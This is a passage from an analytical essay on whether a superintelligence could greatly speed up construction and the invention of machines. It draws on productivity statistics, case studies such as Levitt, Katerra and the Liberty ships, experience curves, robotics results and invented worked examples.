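A site also has room for only so many workers. If a building of 10,000 square metres needs 200,000 hours of labour, and each worker needs 25 square metres to stay out of the others' way, at most 400 people can work at once. They would finish in twelve and a half weeks if each worked 40 hours a week, or in three weeks if shifts kept all 400 places filled around the clock. No real site could finish that fast, because crews can't work on the upper floors until those floors have been built.

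Each of these limits comes from a particular method. Builders can add chemicals that make concrete harden faster, or buy slabs that have already hardened in a factory. They can lay dry boards instead of wet screed, and bolt pieces together on the ground so that the crane makes fewer lifts. Each change adds a cost, such as a bigger crane or a more expensive mix. A superintelligence would presumably find more of these changes than people have, and judge better which ones are worth paying for.

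### One schedule worked through

An invented project shows how these savings combine. Before any savings, it takes 60 weeks: 8 for design, 12 for the permit, 10 for procurement, 28 for the physical stages from foundations to fit-out, and 2 for inspection. Each stage starts only when the previous one ends. Each row of the table includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Design | Permit | Procurement | Physical stages | Inspection | Total weeks | Speed-up |
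|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 10 | 28 | 2 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Near-perfect thinking | 1 | 12 | 10 | 21 | 2 | 46 | 1.3 |
| Parts ordered during the permit wait | 1 | 12 | 10 | 21 | 2 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Three shifts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 24 | 2.5 |
| Two-week permit | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 2.7 |

From the third row on, the permit and procurement run side by side, so only the longer of them counts towards the total.

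Near-perfect thinking does little to shorten the project through design alone. Even if design took no time, the project would still last 52 weeks. Half of the 14 weeks saved come from the building site, where the example assumes that better planning cuts the physical stages by a quarter. This matches the generous estimate from the Finnish videos and is more than the 12% to 18% that the industrial planning methods may have saved. A radically better building method, which the example leaves out, could save more.

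Ordering parts before the permit arrives doesn't require great intelligence. Many builders wait because officials may demand changes that make the parts useless. An AI that could predict what the officials will accept would lower this risk, so some of these ten weeks may also count as a gain from greater intelligence.

The next saving comes from hiring more people. Three weeks of the physical stages are hardening and drying, which extra shifts can't shorten because they already continue through the night. The other 18 weeks are work, which three shifts can finish in 6. This cuts the physical stages from 21 weeks to 9, but occupies three crews for 27 crew-weeks in total, compared with 21 for a single crew. Unless the crews can work elsewhere while the concrete hardens, each finishes fewer buildings per year than before.

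In this example, better thinking and earlier ordering make one project 1.7 times faster, but each crew finishes only about 1.3 times as many buildings a year, because it still spends 21 weeks on each instead of 28. Also working in three shifts makes the project 2.5 times faster overall, but each crew then finishes fewer buildings a year than it would without the extra shifts.

The last row shows the effect of the critical path. Cutting the permit by ten weeks saves only two, because the builder still has to wait ten weeks for parts. If suppliers delivered in two weeks while the permit still took twelve, the project would save no time. If both took two weeks, the project would save ten weeks and finish in 14, 4.3 times faster than at the start, though someone who tested either change alone would conclude that it hardly mattered.

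### Record builds

Builders who claim records usually count time only from the start of work on site. Counted that way, the invented project takes 28 weeks at first and 9 at its fastest, a speed-up of 3.1 times instead of 2.7. The times quoted for famous fast builds also leave out other things.

In 1930 and 1931, builders put up the Empire State Building in little more than a year, using thousands of workers and steel that arrived already cut to size. The planners set a steady pace for the trades, which they called a pacemaker, much as takt planners do now. That time excludes the demolition of the hotel that stood on the site, the digging of the foundations and most of the design.

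Tesla's first factory in Shanghai reportedly took 168 days to build. These were probably working days, since Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and began trial production that October. Such a factory is mostly a large, simple hall, which many crews can work on at once. The local authorities also wanted the factory and approved it quickly.

In 2015 the Chinese company Broad assembled a 57-storey tower in Changsha in a few weeks of work on site. It could do so because its factory had already done much of the work, spending months making the pieces. The few weeks exclude that factory time and a long interruption when the tower was partly built.

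In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its Colossus data centre in Memphis running within months. It moved into an existing factory building, so the hardest physical stages were finished years before. It also paid heavily for speed, and ran gas turbines for electricity before it had air permits for them.

A superintelligence with the same money, machines and permissions should be able to match these builds, as with the three-hour house, but ordinary buildings wouldn't necessarily go up as fast. The owners of these projects had strong reasons to hurry and could pay for large crews or a large stock of prefabricated parts. Even with an equally good plan, the owner of a small block of flats would have to decide whether moving in six months earlier was worth paying for a night shift.

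## Why building has not become more productive as knowledge grew

According to official American figures, each construction worker produces less than in 1970, even though engineers have since gained cheap computers, drawing software and half a century of research on materials and structures. If a shortage of knowledge had been holding builders back, each worker should now produce much more.

### The American record

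Economists usually measure a builder's output by value added, which is what a firm earns from a job minus what it pays for materials and bought-in services. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) found that value added per US construction worker, adjusted for prices, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. In the 1950s and well into the 1960s, it had grown faster than in the rest of the economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond estimates that output per worker in the whole economy more than tripled between 1948 and 2023, while in construction it was back at its 1948 level.

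The measured decline in construction productivity depends heavily on how the figures are adjusted for prices. Until 1969, the price indexes for construction and for the whole economy both rose by 2.4% a year. From 1970, the construction index rose by 5.5% a year and the general one by 3.4%. Over 50 years, that difference makes construction prices about 2.7 times as high relative to general prices as they were at the start. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index for construction too, the decline disappeared, and construction productivity nearly kept pace with the rest of the economy. So either builders became less efficient and charged more for the same building, or the construction index misses improvements in quality.

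Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other reasons why building prices might have risen so fast. Materials prices had moved in line with general prices, construction wages had grown only slightly faster than other wages, and profit margins had barely changed. They then counted homes, which requires no price index. The table combines their counts with figures on labour hours from *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025) by Brian Potter, who writes about the building industry for the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

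| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per construction worker | 1970 to 2020 | about 40% lower |
| Single-family homes completed per employee | early 1990s to late 2010s | 11% lower |
| Floor area of those homes per employee | 1990 to 2020 | 0.5% a year higher |
| Labour hours per 100 square feet of house | 1962 to today | 2% higher |

It is safer to conclude that construction productivity has hardly risen than that it has fallen by 40%. Physical measures suggest stagnation, and they miss some improvements, since a modern house has more bathrooms, uses less energy and has to withstand stronger winds and earthquakes. Government researchers who built better price indexes for parts of the industry found smaller declines, and in some cases modest growth.

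Goolsbee and Syverson also found that builders' output per unit of purchased inputs rose until the late 1960s and then fell for half a century, although better engineering should have let them use less material for the same building. But this measure depends on the same disputed price index for buildings, so it doesn't independently confirm the decline.

Other countries have done little better. Across 29 countries, construction productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year from 1996 to 2019, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies. Construction productivity fell in 16 of those countries. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated?* describes the problem as common to rich countries but worst in the United States. Conditions specific to the United States can therefore explain only part of it.

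### Small projects and small firms

Building did become more productive for part of the twentieth century. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) traced the number of homes built per American construction worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell. By their estimate, an employee of a general contractor built 0.96 homes a year in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022. Over roughly the same period, annual output per car worker rose from about 5 cars to 25.

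The best-known builder of the boom years was Levitt & Sons, which bought farmland on Long Island in 1947 and built more than 17,000 nearly identical houses there. The firm divided the work into 26 steps, and a separate team went from house to house doing each step. It timed the workers' movements, assembled parts in advance and finished more than 35 houses a day. According to Vernon, methods like these cut costs by 20% to 30%.

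D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use regulation for much of the stagnation in building productivity. In their model, local officials are more likely to reject a large project, so builders propose small ones. One manager can oversee two sites of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred sites of two houses, so firms shrink along with their projects. A small firm can spread the cost of new technology over only a few houses, so it invests less in it.

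The model expresses the limit on a manager's attention as a rising cost:

cost multiplier for a firm's s-th project = s^(1/ω)

A higher ω means the manager copes better with many sites. If ω is 5 (an invented value), the tenth project costs about 1.6 times as much to build as an identical first one. If AI supervisors raised ω to 20, it would cost only 1.12 times as much. The theory is about regulation, but part of the damage it describes comes from a shortage of supervision, which copies of a capable AI could relieve without any change in the law.

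Homebuilding firms are small. Two fifths of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. The share of new single-family homes built in the largest 1% of projects fell from 37% in 1950–51 to 24% in 2018–19. Firms with at least 500 employees build more than four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms.

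It is much less clear how much of that advantage comes from size itself, since well-run firms also tend to grow. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that if half of the advantage comes from size, American home builders would be about 60% more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. If only a tenth comes from size, the gain is 12%. Counting homes per employee may also overstate the productivity of large builders, who may leave more of the work to subcontractors. When the researchers subtracted payments to subcontractors from revenue, their results for all construction implied that a firm a hundred times larger earns only about 1.6 times as much per employee.

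The evidence that regulation is why building firms are small is suggestive at best. Regulation tightened at about the time productivity began to fall, and revenue per construction employee is about 5% lower in areas where rules are one standard deviation stricter on a commonly used index. But strict areas differ from lax ones in many other ways.

Another explanation, from Vernon, is that mass building ended because buyers wanted more variety. D'Amico and colleagues found little sign of this in house prices. Homes in large developments sell at a discount of less than 2% compared with similar homes nearby, so buyers apparently don't pay much to avoid a house like their neighbour's.

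### Machines and software

*The Economist*, in an article summarised by Planetizen, blamed construction's poor productivity on low investment in equipment and on the industry being split among too many firms. Builders may still use too few machines, but a drop in investment doesn't explain why they became less productive. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction's capital stock had grown 7.8-fold since 1950, compared with 6.5-fold in the whole economy, with no noticeable slowdown after 1970.

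The figures for software and research bear more directly on the question of intelligence. The national accounts record no such assets in construction before 1970. Afterwards the industry accumulated them faster than the economy as a whole, yet its productivity still fell behind, which counts against the expectation that better software will transform building. But the industry started from nothing, and in 2020 software, research and similar assets still made up only 4.0% of its capital, compared with 7.4% across the economy. Per employee, it had about a tenth as much of these assets as the economy as a whole.

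### One-off sites and separate trades

Potter mainly blames the nature of the work. Manufacturers improve a process by repeating it many times, but building sites differ in slope, soil, climate and the position of the water pipes. Requirements also differ among the roughly 20,000 local authorities that issue permits in the United States. Even single-family houses, the largest market, number only about a million a year, compared with 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones.

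Dividing the work among many contractors also makes new building methods harder to adopt. The founder of a company that sells prefabrication technology told ASCE (2026) that an average house can need 24 subcontractors. Drawings often leave out details, which each trade fills in using unwritten know-how. This works well when everyone builds in the usual way. A new method needs fuller drawings and retrained workers, and if one trade misunderstands it, the project may run far over budget.

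Potter points out that building costs kept rising even as drywall, power tools, roof trusses and factory-made windows spread through the industry. Some of these inventions clearly saved labour, but other costs grew by at least as much as the inventions saved, and nobody has fully explained which costs offset the savings.

### Why factory-built houses save so little

Prefabrication should overcome many of these problems, but its savings have been modest. A factory keeps out the rain, brings the work to machines that stay in one place, and lets a worker repeat the same task all day. These methods made cars cheap, and people have predicted for generations that they would do the same for houses. Andrew McCoy, who directs a housing research centre in Virginia, estimates in an article from RICS, the surveyors' professional body, that prefabrication can cut the cost of building a new home by up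 to 10%.

A large saving in labour can produce only a small saving in cost. Suppose a conventional house costs 100, split equally between materials and labour. The equal split follows Potter's figures for American houses, and the other numbers are invented. A factory cuts the labour by 40%, which saves 20. The materials cost the same, because lumber, drywall and concrete already come from large and efficient factories. But the house has to be shipped in pieces, which need extra structure to withstand the journey and extra connectors to join them on arrival. If that adds 4, and transport and cranes add 6, the house costs 90.

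Transport also limits how many houses a factory can sell. Potter puts the usual range at about a day's drive, so a company has to build many small factories instead of one large one. Builders on conventional sites also already buy many components from factories. A study by the American Enterprise Institute, summarised by Pro Builder, found that they increasingly rely on such components, with some cost savings. A company that sells whole prefabricated houses therefore has to compete with builders who already get some of the easiest savings from factory production.

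The American company Katerra tried to do everything itself, from design and manufacturing to site work. It planned to frame one building with 25 workers, where a competitor had proposed 150, though some of the labour moved to the factory. Katerra went bankrupt in 2021. TBPN Digest's *Why construction productivity keeps falling* (2025), a summary of an interview with Potter, calls the company a $2.3 billion failure and attributes the failure to one-off projects on sites too varied for repetition.

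Poor management may have mattered as much. Buteau's *Lessons from Brian Potter* quotes Potter as saying that architects preferred products they already knew, and that Katerra spent months or years designing its own products without building a prototype. The Builder's Daily's *Epitaphs aside, the path Katerra blazed* defends the business model by pointing to Sekisui House, a very large Japanese builder that works on similar principles. Sekisui's success shows that such a company can survive, but not that it builds more cheaply than its competitors.

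Sweden is a better test of prefabrication than any one company, because factories there build about 85% of single-family homes. Helena Lidelöw, a Swedish specialist interviewed in Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track*, attributes this to consistent building codes and contracts and a national network of suppliers, all of which American prefabricators lack. If the lack of these were the main obstacle to cheaper building, Swedish houses should have become much cheaper to build. In *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, Potter finds little evidence that prefabrication has lowered the cost of single-family houses or raised productivity. He finds somewhat better evidence for blocks of flats, but is not confident of it.

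American mobile homes are the main exception. Excluding land, they typically cost about half as much per square foot as houses built on site, partly because they are smaller and plainer. They also have a single national code, which grew out of the federal programme Operation Breakthrough. Ivan Rupnik, a researcher who appears in The Star's *How to build a house like a Volvo* (2024), concludes from this history that the barriers to fast home building are institutional, not technological. Sweden's experience suggests that good institutions are not enough, and that a factory saves most when the product is also simple and varies little.

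### Was intelligence ever the constraint?

One reading of this record is that a lack of intelligence was never what held builders back. They got better engineering, tools and software, but still took about as many hours to build a house. Productivity grew fastest between the late 1930s and 1970, before most of the software existed. Builders still faced varied sites, heavy materials and growing regulation, which a cleverer planner wouldn't have changed.

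But more knowledge in the world doesn't mean more thought about each house, because an engineer's time is expensive and a plan for one awkward plot is of little use on the next. Potter, quoted by The Builder's Daily, says that homes are designed unusually cheaply compared with other products, and that builders very rarely bring the subcontractors together at the start to agree on a design. If this is right, human intelligence was too scarce and expensive to spend on one-off sites, and cheap AI would remove that obstacle.

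A simple condition shows when detailed planning is worth its price:

n × s > F

F is the cost of the planning, n is the number of houses that can use the plan, and s is the saving on each house. Suppose planning as careful as Levitt's costs $1 million and saves $30,000 a house (both figures are invented). The planning would pay for itself only if the builder put up at least 34 similar houses. If AI could do the same planning for $10,000, it would pay for itself on a single house.

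Levitt's results fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. Repetition also gave his teams practice and kept his machines busy, and AI can't give a one-off house those advantages. Even if planning produced all of the 20% to 30% saving that Vernon reports, which is unlikely, matching it on every site would still leave at least 70% of the cost. The savings from cheaper labour are limited too. Construction makes up about 60% of the price of a new American house, and labour is about half of that, so halving labour costs would lower the price by about 15% if nothing else changed. Radically better designs could save more by also using less material.

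Large public works are evidence against the idea that productivity stagnated only because thinking was too expensive. Highway and subway projects have the budget for as many engineers as they need, so their productivity should have risen even while that of housebuilding stagnated. Instead, the real cost of a mile of American highway tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to research that D'Amico and colleagues cite. New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, compared with $327 million for similar tunnelling in Berlin. Regulation probably explains some of this. Potter also notes that American transit agencies outsource much of their design and construction work and then manage the contractors badly, so even well-funded projects may lack good judgement.

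The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that better general knowledge or ordinary software will transform building, but it can't rule out large gains from cheap, expert attention to every site, which nobody has tried on a large scale. A trial could begin with human planners, paid by a research fund. They would give half of a group of small builders, chosen at random, fully coordinated drawings, exact cutting lists and a daily schedule agreed with every subcontractor, while the other half worked as usual. Both halves would have similar crews, plots and local rules.

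The researchers would count labour hours per square metre, including any hours that moved to a factory. If a lack of planning was holding one-off sites back, hours should fall by well over the 12% to 18% that planning methods may have saved on large industrial projects. If hours barely changed, the varied sites and separate trades would look like the obstacle, at least for planners of human ability. Including some builders of large, uniform estates would help to separate the effect of planning from that of repetition. If one-off houses with free planning still took many more hours than identical houses with the same planning, repetition would probably explain the rest of the gap. Extra thinking can't replace repetition unless it also leads to ways of making the houses more alike.

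## What inventing better machines takes besides intelligence

Better planning helps people use the tools they already have, but the largest gains in physical work came from new tools, especially machines that replaced muscle. If a superintelligence could invent such machines quickly, the modest gains from guidance and planning would matter much less.

### Shovels and excavators

A hand shovel holds about 6 to 8 litres of earth, according to the reference site Engineers Edge, while an excavator's bucket holds roughly 400 to 9,000 litres. Suppose a labourer lifts 7 litres every ten seconds and an excavator driver empties an 800-litre bucket every thirty seconds (the timings are invented). The labourer moves about 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the driver moves 96, about 38 times as much. This comparison favours the excavator by leaving out the people who build and repair it, but it also favours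 the labourer by assuming that he or she never tires.

Smarter ways of shovelling by hand raised output far less than the excavator did. Frederick Taylor claimed that choosing the right shovel for each material, along with training and better pay, raised the amount each man moved at Bethlehem Steel from 16 tons a day to 59. Even if his figures are right, that is a gain of 3.7 times, about a tenth of the excavator's.

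Other machines also multiplied output per worker. In Jerome (1934), *Changes in Mechanization*, an American contractor estimates that three men with an engine and compressed-air drills did the work of 12 to 15 men with hand tools. According to Construction Equipment's *Early Operating Costs Included Coal and Mule Feed*, a truck maker claimed in 1916 that its dump truck did the work of 15 two-mule teams, each with its own driver. The true figure may have been lower, since this was a sales claim.

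*Long-Term Impact of Equipment Technology on Labor Productivity* (Goodrum and Haas, 2004) examined 200 construction activities between 1976 and 1998. Output per worker grew much more in activities whose equipment had changed significantly. It tended to rise when machines supplied more of the energy, took over more of the control or could do a wider range of work. *U.S. Construction Labor Productivity Trends, 1970-1998* (Haas, Borcherding and colleagues, 1999) looked at a few tasks, from digging trenches by hand to compacting soil with heavy rollers. The study concluded that technology and falling real wages were probably the main reasons for improvement, and that management was not a leading one.

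Both studies relied on manuals that contractors use to price jobs, which are a rough guide to what crews did. Potter used the same kind of manual to follow 40 tasks from 1954 to 2003 and found that output per worker did not improve on average. So it is unclear how much building tasks improved overall, but the tasks that got new machines seem to have improved most.

Intelligence still mattered, because people had to think of the machines. But thinking helped most when it led to a machine, and that usually took a long time.

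### From first machine to ordinary use

Woof's *hydraulic excavator developments* says William Otis designed the first steam shovel in 1835 for building railways. It ran on rails. According to Jerome, American road builders first used power shovels in about 1910, but the machines spread slowly in road building until manufacturers fitted caterpillar tracks around 1920. The basic machine therefore took about 85 years to become convenient for building roads.

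Part of the delay came from waiting for other inventions. Early corn pickers took their power from a wheel that turned as they moved, so they worked badly on slippery ground. They became much more useful once a tractor's engine could drive them directly. Coal-loading machines went through about forty years of experiments before sales rose sharply. They loaded about 2 million tons in 1923 and almost 38 million in 1929.

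A superintelligence might have seen much sooner that a power shovel needed tracks and a small engine, but someone would still have had to make the engine and find a contractor willing to buy the machine. More than half of the 49 building contractors in Jerome's survey said they had made no labour-saving changes in five years. Haas and colleagues point out that a builder who tries a new technology may risk the whole firm for a temporary lead, since competitors can copy the technology once it works. Cheap AI could help the builder judge the risk, but the builder would still bear the loss if the machine failed on site.

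### Experiments that have to follow one another

Inventors usually build a prototype, test it, learn what is wrong and build another. If they need n rounds, and each takes a time d for design, b for building and e for testing, then

development time = n × (d + b + e)

Suppose a machine takes 12 rounds to develop, and each of the three steps in a round takes two months. Development then takes six years. If design became instantaneous, development would still take four years. If better thinking also cut the number of rounds from 12 to 4, it would take 16 months. In this example, choosing better experiments saves more time than thinking faster.

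Even a perfect thinker needs a minimum number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 designs works and nobody knows which. Testing them one by one could take 1,023 tests. An experimenter who could devise tests that each ruled out half of the remaining designs would need only 10. No intelligence could guarantee success with fewer yes-or-no tests, because nine answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

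An inventor can get round this limit by bringing in other information. Existing theory may rule out most designs beforehand, and a test with many sensors reveals more than whether the machine worked. The inventor can also test many designs at once, but that takes more workshops and test equipment. A superintelligence with few machines would probably do best to measure as much as possible in each experiment.

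Simulation could replace some rounds of testing. Engineers understand steel well enough to test a frame on a computer before anyone cuts a beam. Wet mortar, loose soil and flexible cables are much harder to simulate, because small differences in moisture or friction can change how they move. Running a simulation more times won't correct a wrong friction figure, so the AI needs measurements from the real material first. A good simulator could then replace many later tests.

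Showing that a machine is reliable takes a lot of data too. Suppose engineers must show that a robot crane drops a load less than once in N lifts. If its true failure rate were exactly one in N, the chance of seeing no failure in k lifts would be about e^(−k/N). That chance falls to 5% when k is about 3N. If the limit is one dropped load in 100,000 lifts, the engineers need about 300,000 lifts without a failure. One crane making 100 lifts a day would take more than eight years, while a hundred cranes would take a month.

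When a trial can be split across many machines, adding machines saves far more time than extra thought, unless engineers understand the possible failures well enough to justify a shorter trial. Ageing is harder to speed up, since testing a hundred roofs for one year doesn't show what happens to a roof after twenty. Laboratories can use heat and strong light to age materials faster, but they must then show that this resembles real weathering. Potter notes that most new building systems need significant testing at a major laboratory before building professionals will specify them.

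### Know-how that nobody has written down

Making advanced machines can depend on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often can't state. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company does it. The knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among many employees.

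Smith's main evidence is that China would have stolen the method if copying a blueprint or hiring a few former employees had been enough. This is suggestive, though Zeiss's specialised equipment and suppliers may also be hard to copy. He gives a similar account of rare-earth refining, where Chinese firms have spent four decades learning to separate the metals cheaply.

Smith also suggests how AI could weaken this barrier. Workers would wear glasses and gloves that recorded what they did, while sensors monitored the process throughout the plant. An AI could combine the records, suggest small changes and learn from the results. It would need to handle huge amounts of data quickly, but wouldn't have to be cleverer than a good engineer.

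Production can improve quickly once it starts. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson found that defects per car at an American plant fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks of production, as Chicago Booth reports. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, having watched it work for a week, and never had the first shift's high initial defect rate. Much of what the first shift had learned therefore either passed quickly to other people or was already built into the equipment and procedures.

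But recording workers helps only if there are skilled workers to record and their employer agrees. Zeiss could use such a system to improve its own mirrors, while a competitor without access to Zeiss's employees would have to rediscover their tricks by experiment. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than Zeiss did, but it would still have to polish a lot of glass to learn them.

### What production teaches

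Manufacturers go on learning after a machine goes on sale. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, describes how the cost of a product falls by a steady share each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost of the x-th unit = cost of the first unit × x^(−b)

Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For illustration, if the cost falls by 20% per doubling, b is about 0.32, and total production must grow to 8.6 times its current level to halve the cost. If the cost falls by only 10%, total production must grow to 96 times its current level. A company that had made 1,000 robots would have to make about 8,600 in total to halve its cost in the first case, and 96,000 in the second.

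American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell sharply. Economists long attributed this mostly to practice. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used archive records to show that the yards had also invested heavily in equipment, and that the estimated effect of learning depends on whether the calculation includes that investment. Part of the labour saving also came at the expense of quality.

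In an earlier draft, Thompson (1997) made a stronger claim, attributing virtually all of the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of the yard. The lower quality was serious, because some ships developed fractures that endangered their crews. If the equipment accounted for most of the rise, cleverer shipbuilders would still have needed it.

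It is usually hard to tell whether experience in making a product lowers its cost, because a cheaper product also sells more, which gives its makers more experience. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids this problem by studying American war production, where orders depended much more on the fighting than on prices. It uses 152 records of labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 products. About half of the fall in costs was associated with experience in making the particular product, and about half with general improvement over time.

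Production of one model of Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. This suggests that labour per car depended more on the total made so far than on the current rate of production. The pattern was different for other products, and experience cut some costs much more than others.

Lafond and colleagues count as experience anything that grows with total production, including research, so their result doesn't mean that half of all cost reductions have to wait for practice. An AI that collected data from every robot a factory made could learn more from each one than a human team does, which would make costs fall faster as production grew. But the robots would still have to be made before the AI could learn from them. The AI could also speed up the general improvement by advancing other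 technologies.

### Whether intelligence itself runs out

Some researchers doubt that minds far more intelligent than the best humans would learn much more from the same experiments. The AI researcher François Chollet, in posts quoted by Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because he regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. A mind close to that limit has little left to gain. If the best inventors already extracted 60% of what an experiment could teach (an invented figure), a perfect mind would learn at most 1.67 times as much from it. Chollet accepts that clever humans are still below the limit. His argument is weaker the further below it they are, and nobody has measured that gap.

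The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about irreducible error, the error in a forecast that comes from chance and that no forecaster could remove. They think trained people are already close to this limit in many areas, and predict that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than teams of trained people.

This argument is weaker for machines than for elections. A bricklaying robot doesn't have to predict the exact size of the next brick if it can measure the brick and adjust. More data can also reduce an error that looked irreducible, as when an engineer drills another hole before designing the foundations. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, makes a point that applies more directly to invention. He says a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

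A longer-running disagreement is about what has driven technology so far. If human thinking was the main limit, AI that thinks better could cause an explosion of invention. Sceptics point out that human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, while tools have improved enormously, each generation helping to make the next. They add that computers have beaten people at calculation for decades, yet world economic growth slowed from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. They expect AI to continue this gradual pattern, with thinking as one bottleneck among many.

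The record is also compatible with an explosion. Calculation is only one part of an inventor's job, and by Amdahl's law, speeding it up does little while people still do the rest. AI that could do all the thinking would be a much bigger change than a faster calculator. Growth may also have slowed for reasons unrelated to computers, such as ageing populations.

Even if Chollet is right about individual minds, AI could have large advantages in numbers, speed and data. A laboratory could assign an AI expert to every experiment, who could analyse each result within minutes instead of waiting for the next meeting. Smith adds that human collaboration is slow because people must simplify what they know before explaining it. An AI could look for patterns in the full records of thousands of sites at once.

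He suggests that some of these patterns may be what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but still reliable enough to use. His example is language, which AI can write fluently even though linguists never reduced it to simple rules. Soil and wet mortar may be similar. But AI learned language from an enormous amount of existing text, and nobody has a comparable record of how soil behaves under a bucket. Collecting one would take time and many machines.

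### Robots on building sites

Construction robots can take decades to get from prototype to ordinary use. In 1999 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described an excavator that found a truck with laser scanners, decided where to dig and loaded the truck without a driver, as fast as human operators could. In 2021 a team from Baidu and the University of Maryland reported an autonomous excavator that could run for more than 24 hours and moved about as much per hour as one with a human operator. Most excavators still have drivers, more than 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon machine was described.

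Neither robot dug much faster than a person, probably because the engine and bucket limit the speed whoever is in control. The gain comes from saving the driver's time and working longer hours. In mining, where trucks follow fixed routes on private roads, driverless trucks have been used commercially since 2008. The mining company Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than an ordinary one, and that loading and hauling costs were about 15% lower.

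On construction sites, partial automation is more common. KHL's *Five earthmoving technology trends in 2026* cites a study by Trimble, which sells this kind of equipment, in which assisted steering cut soil compaction time by over 29%. In KHL's own survey, just under 70% of respondents said that automated machine control had measurably improved their projects' speed or budget control, but they weren't comparing matched projects.

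Bricklaying machines have been disappointing people for longer. A British inventor demonstrated one in 1967, and around 2015 the American company Construction Robotics brought out a robot called SAM. The company said it laid 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with 300 to 600 for a mason. But people still had to set it up, lay the difficult corners and clean off the extra mortar, so output per person rose by less than these figures suggest.

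In Australia, the engineer Mark Pivac began working on automated bricklaying in the 1990s, and in 2018 his company's machine built the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days. It used large blocks and glue instead of ordinary bricks and mortar. Changing the material to suit the machine avoided one of the hardest parts of the task. But bricklaying robots were still rare in 2025, decades after the first attempts.

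Plasterboard is difficult for robots to install because the sheets are large, heavy and easy to break. In 2018 a Japanese research institute demonstrated a humanoid robot that could pick up a sheet and screw it to a wall, though much more slowly than a person. Companies have since brought robots onto sites to spray and sand the joints after people have put up the boards, but most of the published timings come from the robots' makers. An alternative is to invent a replacement for plasterboard. Potter says many builders would love one, but all those tried so far cost substantially more.

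Robots that print the floor plan onto bare concrete have an easier job, because the floor is flat and the ink weighs almost nothing. Their makers claim the robots work several times as fast as people with tape measures and chalk. If marking out takes 1% of the labour on a building (an illustrative figure), doing it instantly saves only that much, though accurate lines may also prevent mistakes by other trades.

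### Robots for many different tasks

A general-purpose robot could avoid the need to invent a new machine for each trade. Its body may already be closer to ready than its software. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University showed that a person could cook and clean by remotely controlling a pair of robot arms on wheels, with equipment costing about $32,000. On its own, the robot could do only a few tasks that people had taught it. Intelligence seems to be a large part of what such a robot lacks, and better software could improve every existing copy at once.

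The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that this underestimates the human hand. People rely heavily on touch, and videos of their work don't record the forces they feel. Robots have far fewer touch sensors, and researchers have little touch data to train them with. If he is right, more intelligent robots will still need better hands and many hours of physical practice to match a plumber.

Companies that use robots report their best results on narrow tasks. Amazon's engineers wrote in 2025 that a robotic system had placed more than 500,000 items on crowded warehouse shelves at about human speed. Results were much weaker in a Stanford competition that year, which tested broader ability with 50 simulated household tasks. The winning entry earned about 26% of the available score.

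These results date from 2025, and control software has probably improved since. Smith observed in 2026 that many AI researchers were moving into robotics. But as of late 2026, there is no strong independent evidence that a general-purpose robot can replace an ordinary labourer on a building site, where the ground is uneven and the work changes every day. Robotics is a promising use for greater intelligence, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that robots could replace labourers immediately.

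### Estimating one technology at a time

Ajeya Cotra has forecast near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, and these would be much harder to invent than a bricklaying robot. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers test such claims by estimating how long each technology would take to develop, under stated assumptions about the AIs. They might assume, for example, that each AI can do any remote job and needs the computing power of one high-end chip.

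The method builds on exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a future machine is possible. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. These examples also show that a machine was possible but not how soon anyone could build it, which is what Cotra forecasts.

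The method is easier to apply to a bricklaying robot. Suppose AI experts think instantly and need only the four rounds of building and testing in the earlier example, which take 16 months. A workshop then spends four months making 100 robots for a reliability trial. If the robots are allowed at most one dangerous mistake per million bricks, they have to lay 3 million bricks without one. At 1,000 bricks a day each, that takes a month. The design is ready after 21 months, and building a factory takes another 12. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a superintelligence could plausibly cut decades of development to two or three years, nearly all of it spent building and testing.

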